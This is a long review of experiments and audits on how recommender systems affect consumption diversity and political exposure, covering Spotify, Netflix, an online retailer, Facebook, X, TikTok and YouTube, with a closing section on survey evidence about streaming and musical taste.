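In the best-known experiment of this kind on a music service, Spotify tested two ways of recommending podcasts to 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries from 18 April to 2 May 2019. None of these users had played or followed a podcast on Spotify before. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*.

Both groups saw a shelf of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For the control group, Spotify filled it with the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age bracket and country. For the other group, Spotify filled it with podcasts that a neural network predicted each person would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. Spotify fixed all the lists in advance, so neither group's behaviour could affect the other's suggestions and the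 experiment contained no feedback loop.

Personalisation raised the share of users who played a podcast from 4.8% to 6.5%, and streams per user by 28.90%, from 0.077 to 0.099. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have tried one anyway streamed an estimated 0.082 fewer podcasts each.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of each person's streams across thirteen podcast categories, using natural logarithms. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.51% lower with personalised recommendations (0.549, compared with 0.620 without). This comparison may still be biased despite random assignment, because personalisation also changed who played a podcast. If it attracted many people who wanted a single true-crime series, the average would be lower even if nobody's listening had narrowed.

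The team therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have played a podcast under either version, and found a similar fall of 11.29%. These people cannot be identified directly, so the team inferred who they were from users' age, gender and time since opening an account. The estimate depends on the assumption that these details capture the relevant differences between users.

Both figures also rest on very little listening. People who tried podcasts streamed an average of only about 1.6 podcasts in the control group and 1.5 in the other. When a podcast had several category tags, the team divided each stream equally among them. One podcast with two tags therefore scores 0.69, which is more than either group's average, while two podcasts that share a single tag score 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts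 with fewer tags. The experiment provides good evidence that personalisation narrowed people's first choices, but little evidence about settled listening habits.

Collective diversity rose. The team calculated what they call intragroup diversity,

ID = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

where n is the number of people who played a podcast, Γⱼ is the share of person j's streams in each category, and Γ̄ is the average of those shares over everyone. It is 0 if everybody listens to the same mix. Personalisation raised it by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The formula probably contains a misprint, because with thirteen categories it can't produce a value above 0.72. But a separate measure points the same way. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, the Gini coefficient of streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening was spread more evenly.

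The effects were largest on the home page, where the shelf was, but some also appeared in other parts of the app.

| Where the stream started | Streams per user | Individual entropy, among listeners | Intragroup diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | +55.75% | −17.70% | +14.04% |
| Elsewhere in the app | +10.47% | −3.31% | No significant change |
| All streams | +28.90% | −11.51% | +5.96% |

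Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations may have changed what people looked for on their own. A simpler explanation is the test's design. The shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so a listener who enjoyed the first episode often had to find the next one through search or their library. That stream would count as coming from elsewhere in the app, although the recommendation had led to it.

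The effects shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared. The team followed both groups until 17 July and concluded that people returned to their usual listening once the personalised suggestions stopped. The first few weeks provide the clearest evidence for this, because in late May Spotify gave the personalised shelf to everyone, including the former control group, though in a less prominent position. After that, the two groups would have become more alike even if the original effect had lasted.

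The paper's main results are the same in its different versions. Holtz and colleagues' first version, from February 2020, gives the fall in individual diversity among people who would have listened anyway as 0.070 points of entropy instead of 11.29%. A sign error in one of its tables also makes personalisation appear to raise individual diversity from 0.549 to 0.620. A later version corrects the error, moves the discussion of how the effects fade from an appendix into the main argument, and adds that companies can "course correct" if they dislike personalisation's effect on listening.

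### A shop with and without recommendations

An earlier experiment at an online shop produced almost the opposite pattern. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) studied the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the site randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to three groups. About 77% saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel of usually six items on each product page, headed either "People who viewed this item also viewed" or "People who purchased this item also purchased".

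Both panels used collaborative filtering. The software based its recommendations on the product on the page and the visitor's own history. Before the test, it learned from 60 days of data from the whole website, and it recalculated the similarities every three days. The two-week test allowed only a few such updates, and most of the visitors supplying new data had seen no recommendations.

Visitors who saw recommendations bought about 5% more items on average than those who didn't. Sales also became more concentrated, according to the 2017 manuscript of Lee and Hosanagar's paper. The Gini coefficient of purchases across product subcategories was higher under both recommendation panels than in the control group, and highest under the panel based on purchases. If the panels had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

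Niche products lost market share even though they sold more. For example, if sales of hits rise from 80 to 100 and sales of niche products from 20 to 22, both groups sell more, but the niche share falls from 20% to 18%. The recommender therefore appears to help niche producers if we measure only sales, but to show popularity bias if we measure only market share.

Individual diversity stayed about the same or rose slightly. However, the individual Gini coefficient was poorly suited to detecting a change because Lee and Hosanagar calculated it over all 963 subcategories in the shop, including those where the person had bought nothing. Someone who buys one item scores 0.9990, and someone who buys one item from each of two subcategories scores 0.9979. All three groups averaged about 0.998.

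The network of products that people bought together suggests that the recommendations helped shoppers explore new kinds of product, but that similar shoppers explored the same ones. Lee and Hosanagar put this more strongly in an earlier conference paper, writing that collaborative filtering led individuals to buy a greater variety of products but pushed them towards the same popular titles. Fleder and Hosanagar had predicted this diversity paradox.

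### Why the two experiments disagree

The control groups explain much of the difference. The shop's control group found products through search and browsing, so the experiment compared collaborative filtering with no recommendations. Spotify's control group saw popularity charts based on country, age and gender. With 17 countries, six age brackets and two genders, there were only 204 different charts for nearly all of the group's 447,536 members. A system that can give each person a different list will almost certainly spread listening more widely.

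Differences between the control groups may also explain the results on individual diversity. A chart of ten hits is likely to mix comedy, news and crime, whereas a personalised list may focus on one interest. At the shop, a visitor who came for a toaster and saw no suggestions might buy only the toaster, so a recommendation could more easily add variety than remove it.

The algorithms also differed. At the shop, all new visitors who opened the same product page saw the same suggestions, which were unlikely to include items that few people had viewed or bought. Spotify's neural network used each person's music listening to recommend podcasts, so two people of the same age in the same country could get quite different ones.

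Holtz and colleagues point out that they measured categories while Lee and Hosanagar measured sales. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gini coefficient rose at the shop and fell at Spotify. Neither experiment shows what would have happened with the other's control group. Spotify kept some users out of all experiments on the home page, so they never saw the podcast shelf, but Holtz and colleagues left these users out of the analysis.

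### Separating appeal from recommendation on Netflix

About 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation. This figure doesn't show how much people would watch without the recommender, since many viewers would have found the same series by searching. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a title's own appeal from the effect of recommending it. The team included Netflix staff and Guy Aridor, an economist who had also worked on the simulation in which users chose items around a circle.

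In their model, the value of a title to a viewer on a given day is the sum of three parts: how well it matches the viewer's taste, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance. The probability that viewer i watches title j is

P(i watches j) = exp(mᵢⱼ + bⱼ) / [1 + Σₖ exp(mᵢₖ + bₖ)]

where m is the match, b is the bonus, which is zero for titles that Netflix doesn't recommend, and the 1 stands for watching nothing. Suppose a title has a 1% chance without a recommendation. A bonus of 1.1 multiplies its weight in the formula by three, and its chance rises to about 2.9%.

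The team estimated the model from 35 days of viewing by about two million Americans, who could choose from around 7,000 titles. Netflix varies some of its recommendations to learn more about people's tastes, so two people with similar histories may see different titles. The team assumed that the remaining differences in what people were shown were effectively random after accounting for what the recommender knew about each viewer.

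Zielnicki and colleagues then asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are so much more likely to watch it than the average viewer who doesn't. The numbers in this example are invented but closely match the proportions they found.

| Out of 10,000 viewers | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 10 watch | 30 watch |
| Viewers whom Netflix would choose for the title | 161 watch | 304 watch |

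The total gap is 294 viewers, from 10 to 304. Just over half of it, 151 viewers, arises because Netflix picks people who were likely to watch anyway. Another 20 come from the effect a recommendation has on anybody. The remaining 123 arise because the chosen viewers respond more strongly to the recommendation than average viewers. In the model's estimates, these parts made up 51.3%, 6.8% and 41.9% of the gap. Counting plays that start from recommendations would attribute all three parts to the recommender.

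The model also estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. The table shows the change in the probability of watching anything on a given day and in two measures of how concentrated viewing is. The Herfindahl index mostly reflects the biggest hits.

| Replacement | Probability of watching | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
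| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering, represents the kind of system Netflix used around 2015. A 37.5% rise in the Herfindahl index is equivalent to spreading viewing evenly over 27% fewer titles. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, probably because most of the 7,000 titles have a tiny share under any system. Someone who used only the Gini coefficient could conclude that the choice of recommender doesn't affect concentration.

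These are all model estimates, as Netflix did not give anyone a home page of random titles. The matrix factorisation model in the comparison was a basic, untuned version. The estimates assume that people would trust random suggestions as much as they trust the current ones, which Zielnicki and colleagues think makes the estimated losses too small. The estimates may also be biased in the other direction, because the model infers people's tastes from viewing histories that the current recommender helped to shape.

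The study used a randomised experiment to check the model. For five weeks, Netflix gave eight groups of about a million users each more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the rest. The team measured what viewers watched instead when a title became less prominent. If a title lost 100 viewers and 30 of them watched a particular film instead, that film's "diversion ratio" was 0.30. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios. This is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of small changes to the home page. Its estimates of the effects of replacing the whole recommender are less certain, because that is a much larger change.

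### Sixty days of improvements

A later Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), relies on random assignment for its main results. It compared two groups drawn from 8,559,252 subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix introduced over the next 60 days. None of these improvements aimed to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

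The improvements made recommendations and viewing less concentrated.

| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Herfindahl index of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Herfindahl index of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Plays per user | +0.62% |
| Different titles per user | +1.2% |

Plays changed only about a fifth as much as recommendations did, so a change in exposure can be much larger than the resulting change in consumption. The shift was from the most popular 5% of titles to the next 45%, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. Individual viewers tried more titles, though not necessarily more kinds of title.

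Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by assuming that a recommender suggests hits when it can't identify what someone would like. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 50 would most enjoy a hit, 40 a moderately popular title and 10 a niche one. If the system identifies half of the middle group and a tenth of the niche group, it recommends the moderately popular title to 20 people, the niche title to one and the hit to the other 79. If an improvement raises those success rates to 60% and 12%, the moderately popular title rises to 24, the niche title stays at about one and the hit drops to about 75. The team assumed that moderately popular titles would gain most, so the explanation isn't independent evidence of that pattern, but the experiment did find it.

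The age of the recommenders may be another reason why the results differ between studies. The shop used a basic form of collaborative filtering in 2013, and in the Netflix model, viewing is much more concentrated under an older method. In *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), an article in Kellogg Insight, Aridor says that recommenders from ten years ago may have had a "clustering problem" that today's system has largely overcome. The holdback experiment supports only part of this claim, because both groups used a recent recommender. It shows that 60 days of improvements reduced concentration slightly, but not which of the many improvements was responsible, or whether viewing is more or less concentrated than it would be with no recommender.

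Online discussion between viewers could also make the experiment underestimate the improved recommender's effect. Aridor notes that a moderately popular title sometimes takes off when Netflix recommends it to the right people and they start discussing it online. Subscribers in both groups can read that discussion, so if the improved recommender helps create a hit this way, people with the old version will watch it too.

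## Experiments and audits on news, social and video feeds

Critics of social feeds make broader claims than critics of Spotify or Netflix. They argue that feeds hide opposing views, favour some kinds of post over others and change people's opinions. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose 10% of the posts from the accounts a liberal follows are conservative, and the platform's ranking raises this share to 20% of the feed. The ranking amplifies conservative posts, but it also shows this person more opposing views, the opposite of a filter bubble. These percentages don't measure whether the person's opinions change.

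### Newest posts first

Koley and Digrajkar (2025) write in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* that Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that Facebook's news feed ranking reduced people's exposure to the other political side, but less than people's own choices did. The Facebook study was observational, so it couldn't show how people would have behaved with a different feed.

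During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked feed. A companion experiment kept Facebook's ranking but removed posts that other people had reshared. Both experiments lasted three months. The table shows how much of people's Facebook feeds came from each political side, using figures from Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

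| Source of the content | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ranked feed without reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded friends, pages and groups | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Those on the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded content for each unit from the other side | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Facebook's ranking increased the shares of both like-minded and opposing content, and the ratio between the two stayed the same. The ranking mainly reduced content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Researchers who measured only like-minded or only opposing content would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the ranking narrowed exposure, as a filter bubble would, or broadened it.

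People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed. The ranked group spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The chronological group therefore probably saw less content from both political sides in total. Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, where other algorithms selected their videos.

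The experiment couldn't remove ranking entirely. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still affected which posts those friends saw and shared. The same problem affects tests on music services when both versions of a recommender are trained on everyone's plays.

Another companion study, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, followed political news links among 208 million American Facebook users. It compared the people who could have seen each link with those who saw it and those who clicked, shared or otherwise engaged with it. The audiences became more politically divided at each step. Links posted by pages and groups had more divided audiences than links posted by friends. Since people choose which pages to follow and groups to join, ranking alone can't account for the division.

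On Twitter, ranking also seems to have favoured some users' own side. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined what real users saw and found that, for 51 participants on the far left, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). It reduced posts from right-leaning accounts by 11.2%, but the evidence for this is weaker because the interval ran from a 32.8% reduction to a 12.4% increase.

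### A moving comparison

The chronological feed had one disadvantage, a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources. Such content made up 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, and its share was 68.8% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. Facebook's algorithm therefore seemed to reduce people's exposure to misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta altered the ranked feed that served as the experiment's control. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and around the election Meta introduced 63 emergency changes, some of them meant to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. In a separate Facebook dataset, untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views after the election.

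If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the untrustworthy share would have been only roughly 22% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, instead of 41%. The true correction may be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, because a surge of false claims about the result could have hidden part of the drop. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthy content differently, by the reputation of news outlets rather than by the record of the users who posted it.

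Guess and colleagues acknowledged that another ranking system might have produced different results, but did not report that Facebook's system changed during the test. The objection is weaker for the political split in the table, because the changes targeted untrustworthy news. But people who see a lot of misinformation may also see a lot of partisan news, so the changes could have affected both. The results cannot be corrected precisely because the exact dates and effects of most of the changes are still not public.

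### Which posts gain on Twitter and X

Measuring amplification also requires a baseline, and studies of Twitter (now X) have mostly used the chronological feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked readers to rate tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores. Anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and 0.75 higher among political tweets. If the scores followed a bell curve, the typical political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological feed.

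Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side after seeing tweets from the ranked feed. These were reactions to individual tweets, and such feelings may pass within minutes.

The ranking may also favour one party. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* reports that Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's algorithm amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a similar tilt in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each participant would see in each of X's two feeds.

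| Posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but ranking gave conservative posts the larger boost. News organisations lost more than half their share and entertainment gained about nine percentage points, and both changes were larger than the shift between left and right.

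The tilt exposed Democrats to more conservative posts, which made up 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. A service can therefore be politically biased and still show some users more of the other side. X looks more like a filter bubble when only activists' posts are counted, because the algorithm gave a larger boost to activists on the user's own side.

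Posts in the ranked feed were also more popular, with a median of 933 likes compared with 40 in the chronological feed. This comparison probably exaggerates how strongly the algorithm favours popular posts over others of the same age, because a chronological feed starts with new posts that have had hardly any time to collect likes.

### Following recommendations with automated accounts

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so a chronological baseline is less useful there. Researchers instead create automated accounts that simulate different interests and compare what TikTok shows them. The method became popular in studies of YouTube, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) traces much of that popularity to Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), who followed recommendations from pseudo-intellectual videos towards the alt-right, a far-right movement.

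An automated account can show where a chain of recommendations leads, but not how many people would follow it. Suppose ten suggestions in a row each lead towards more extreme videos, and real viewers accept each one 30% of the time. An account that follows every suggestion always reaches the end, but only about six in a million viewers would. An audit can also overstate the recommender's influence if its automated account ignores the videos a person would search for.

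*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on YouTube, which found that recommendations could instead lead towards moderate and popular videos. It also describes a study of YouTube's short videos about a Taiwanese election and the South China Sea, in which recommendations quickly moved from politics to entertainment.

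*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the largest political test on TikTok, found an imbalance between the parties. It analysed 323 runs with automated accounts during the presidential campaign. Each week the researchers created 21 accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, while a small control group did not. For the next six days, the accounts watched the first ten seconds of each video that TikTok recommended.

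On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Both groups saw more matching content than the control group, which shows that TikTok personalised their feeds, but the imbalance between them is evidence of amplification.

An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew. It simulated 48 simple recommenders that chose videos in proportion to likes, comments, followers and similar measures, and none reproduced the observed imbalance. This is a demanding test because earlier recommendations affect which videos collect likes, so if TikTok had already favoured Republican videos, adjusting for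 likes would hide part of the bias.

TikTok may also use signals that outsiders can't see. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that a hidden signal could explain the imbalance only if it separated the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did. But if the parties' videos differed very little in likes, even 98 times that difference might not be large.

The labels leave more room for doubt. Language models classified the videos from transcripts, which were available for only 23% of them, although the researchers found no significant partisan difference between videos with and without transcripts. The researchers counted any anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned. A left-wing attack on a Democratic president's foreign policy would therefore count as Republican-aligned, even if it reached a left-wing viewer who agreed with it. The researchers say that the imbalance was concentrated in anti-Democratic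 videos shown to Democratic-leaning accounts, and that foreign policy was one of the main topics (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). Such misclassification might explain part of the result.

The researchers also told Dolan that they measured exposure, not persuasion, and that their results don't show that TikTok intended to favour Republicans. Their accounts represented new users, so people with years of history on the service may see something different.

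### How an early interest takes over a feed

Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok recommends polarising topics more than a harmless one. They first trained 32 automated accounts on 25 cooking videos, followed by 25 about one of four topics: flat-earth claims, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Over the next 15 days, they used a language model to identify the recommended videos that matched each account's interests. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked these videos and skipped the rest.

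About 70% of the recommendations soon matched the accounts' interests, but nearly all of these were cooking videos. After three days, the researchers trained the accounts on another 25 videos about their polarising topic, which made almost no difference.

Another 32 accounts skipped the cooking videos during training but watched and liked any that TikTok recommended later. The table shows how many videos on each polarising topic these accounts received, with eight accounts per topic.

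| Topic | Videos received in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth claims | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of accounts interested in the last three topics. Political and cooking videos together grew to 60–80% of the feeds of accounts interested in politics. Cooking made up about a quarter of the videos and never overtook politics. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics linked to misinformation.

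TikTok recommended thousands of political videos to accounts that began with politics, but very few to accounts that began with cooking and then watched just as many political videos. Suppression alone can't explain this difference, which suggests that an early lead can decide which interest fills a feed. Fleder and Hosanagar's model of shoppers produced the same pattern when a few chance sales put one product ahead. Cooking's general popularity probably contributed too, and training the accounts in the opposite order would separate the two explanations.

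Accounts that began with one political side mostly kept receiving that side, but their feeds didn't clearly become more one-sided. Another four accounts watched and liked political videos from both sides in January 2026. The left-leaning share of the political videos they received rose from about 85% to about 90%. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the opposite imbalance in 2024. Four accounts are too few to establish a general bias, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events at the time may have made left-leaning videos more popular.

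The way researchers program the accounts may also affect the results. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), watching partisan videos alone did not produce a noticeably political feed. The accounts in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also only watched videos, but their feeds did become partisan. Real people also search, follow, comment and leave the app when they get bored, so neither set of accounts reproduces a normal user's feedback loop.

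### Whether feeds change opinions

In Guess and colleagues' experiment, three months of a chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Another experiment in the same project reduced like-minded content on Facebook by about a third, which also had no measurable effect on people's attitudes, including feelings towards the two parties and belief in false claims.

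In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on two political issues with almost 9,000 people. Participants chose real YouTube videos from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards one side. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

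People in this experiment could ignore the recommendations, so the researchers could observe both what the system offered and what people chose, which isn't possible with automated accounts. Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people or from long-term exposure. They also warn that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

Two experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and classified a post as hostile if it had at least four. Hostile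 posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Each change lasted a week and had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Feelings towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
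|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. This makes a shift of two degrees out of 100 sound large, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift lasts for years. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The results for the two groups look oddly similar, given that exposure changed four times as much in one as in the other, but the intervals are so wide that the true effects could differ considerably.

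The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. Both control groups kept X's normal ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm made people more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 people to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They could do this without X's involvement because X let users choose between the two feeds. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the rest the ranked one.

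Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed made political views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If views followed a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. Switching did not significantly change their party loyalties or feelings towards the two parties.

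People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views. The likely explanation, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

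### Why the experiments disagree

The table sets out the main differences.

| Experiment | Change | Length | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Ranked to chronological | Three months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | Balanced to slanted suggestions | Short term | No polarisation detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | About two degrees in feelings towards the other party |
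| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Chronological to ranked | Seven weeks | Political views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranked to chronological | Seven weeks | None detected |

Turning an algorithm off does not necessarily undo its effects. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years may already follow the accounts it suggested and hold the opinions those accounts encouraged. Guess and colleagues could measure the effect of removing Facebook's ranking in 2020, but not the effect of having introduced it. Their result is therefore compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding on X.

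This explanation isn't certain, because participants on X had chosen their original feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated, and used X more for news. The researchers still found the effect after they adjusted for these differences, but people who reject a default setting may differ in traits that no survey measured, such as how they react to unfamiliar posts.

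The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. It made up 13.5% of participants' feeds on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram, compared with about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. The researchers classified content differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Replacing a post on Instagram will therefore usually remove something non-political.

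Changing the whole feed can also have effects that cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political and untrustworthy content but reduced uncivil posts by 43%. If seeing more political posts made people more hostile and seeing fewer uncivil posts made them less so, average hostility could stay the same. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post, which makes an effect on hostility easier to detect.

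Findings also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events but not in party loyalty, which people rarely change within weeks. If they had asked only about party loyalty and polarisation, their results would have closely resembled those from Facebook.

### What applies to music

Music recommendations can affect which songs people save, much as X's algorithm affected which accounts people followed. Those songs stay in a listener's library after the service switches recommendations off, so an experiment that removes recommendations from established users could underestimate their influence. A better test would also introduce recommendations to randomly selected new users and track what they save. Recommendations don't always have lasting effects, however. In Spotify's podcast experiment, most effects faded after the personalised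 shelf disappeared.

If music services respond to the two kinds of training as TikTok did, a new subscriber who plays pop for an evening and jazz the next day may get mostly pop afterwards, even if they like both equally. The effect may be weaker on music services because they use different signals and let people return directly to their favourite albums. Researchers could test this by giving new accounts the same songs in different orders.

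The evidence about anger and political hostility does not apply to music. Songs seldom take a side in an argument, and genres are not opposing camps, so music has no equivalent to the share of content from the other side, a central measure in the Facebook experiments. The small effects on political opinions also do not imply that recommendations have little influence on musical taste, since someone may defend a political view as part of their identity but readily acquire a taste for a new genre.

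Narrowing also works differently in music because recordings are replayed. A social feed mostly shows new posts, so it narrows by returning to the same people or subjects, whereas a music service can play the same recording hundreds of times, and the listener may enjoy it more or tire of it. None of the feed experiments tested how an item's effect changes with repetition.

A chronological feed is hard to imitate in music experiments because sorting by release date would leave out nearly everything recorded before this year, and few listeners would accept that as a neutral selection. Researchers would need another baseline, such as the listener's own library, an editor's playlist or a random selection from artists the listener follows.

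## What listeners and artists report

A log records that someone skipped a song, but not whether they disliked it, had heard it that morning or had just arrived at work. Researchers can ask people why they skipped it and what they would rather have heard, which determines whether a service over-personalises. But people forget what they have listened to, and some describe the taste they would like to have. The most useful studies therefore compare people's answers with their listening history, or change what people hear and question them before and after.

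### Streaming users and non-users in France

Coavoux and Aussant used a 2018 French survey to compare people who used streaming platforms with people who didn't. They measured variety by the number of genres each person said they listened to or watched.

A simple comparison would have been misleading because the two groups differed so much in age and education. People who streamed music were 40 years old on average, while other music listeners were 54. Of the streamers, 21% had a graduate degree, compared with 8% of the other listeners, and 25% had less than a high-school education, compared with 55%.

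The researchers therefore used template matching, which selects non-users who, as a group, closely resemble the users. They matched the groups on six sets of characteristics, including social background, digital habits and childhood cultural activities. The characteristics also included how many musical genres people listened to at age 12 and how many their parents listened to at the time. The table combines the sample sizes in Coavoux and Aussant's supplement with the effects in their preprint.

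| | Streaming users | Non-users before matching | Extra genres among users | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1,953 | 6,015 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Films | 2,046 | 5,980 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Television series | 1,555 | 5,003 | 1.2 | 0.46 |

The effect on music is small, equivalent to one extra genre for every five users, and may not be robust. According to the supplement, the difference in the number of genres people liked was statistically significant only when the researchers dropped the controls for digital habits or added respondents aged 20 and under.

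Users named more genres than similar non-users, which is evidence against a strong filter bubble. But like Datta and colleagues' study of people who started using Spotify, this comparison can't separate the recommender's effect from the catalogue's. If the catalogue adds two genres to what a subscriber watches and the recommender removes 0.8, the subscriber still watches 1.2 more genres than before.

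The differences between music, films and series suggest that the catalogue matters a lot. In 2018, French viewers who didn't stream series relied largely on broadcasters and DVDs, whereas music listeners already had plenty of radio stations, CDs and free videos. Coavoux and Aussant likewise suggest that platforms affect taste mainly by changing cultural markets.

Matching also can't rule out that a new enthusiasm led people both to subscribe and to watch more widely. The researchers checked for effects on things they didn't expect subscribing to change, such as the variety of radio programmes and news people followed, and found none. This makes it less likely that subscribers differed in general curiosity, but the check wouldn't detect a new interest limited to series.

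Counting genres also ignores how much people listen to each one. Someone who plays one jazz album a year can name jazz as readily as someone who plays it every day. A subscriber might therefore name an extra genre while the service's playlists keep most of their listening within one style, as the Spotify logs suggest. In Norway, *Towards streaming as a dominant mode of media use* similarly found that frequent streamers consumed more genres. That survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether streaming broadened their tastes or people with broad tastes streamed more.

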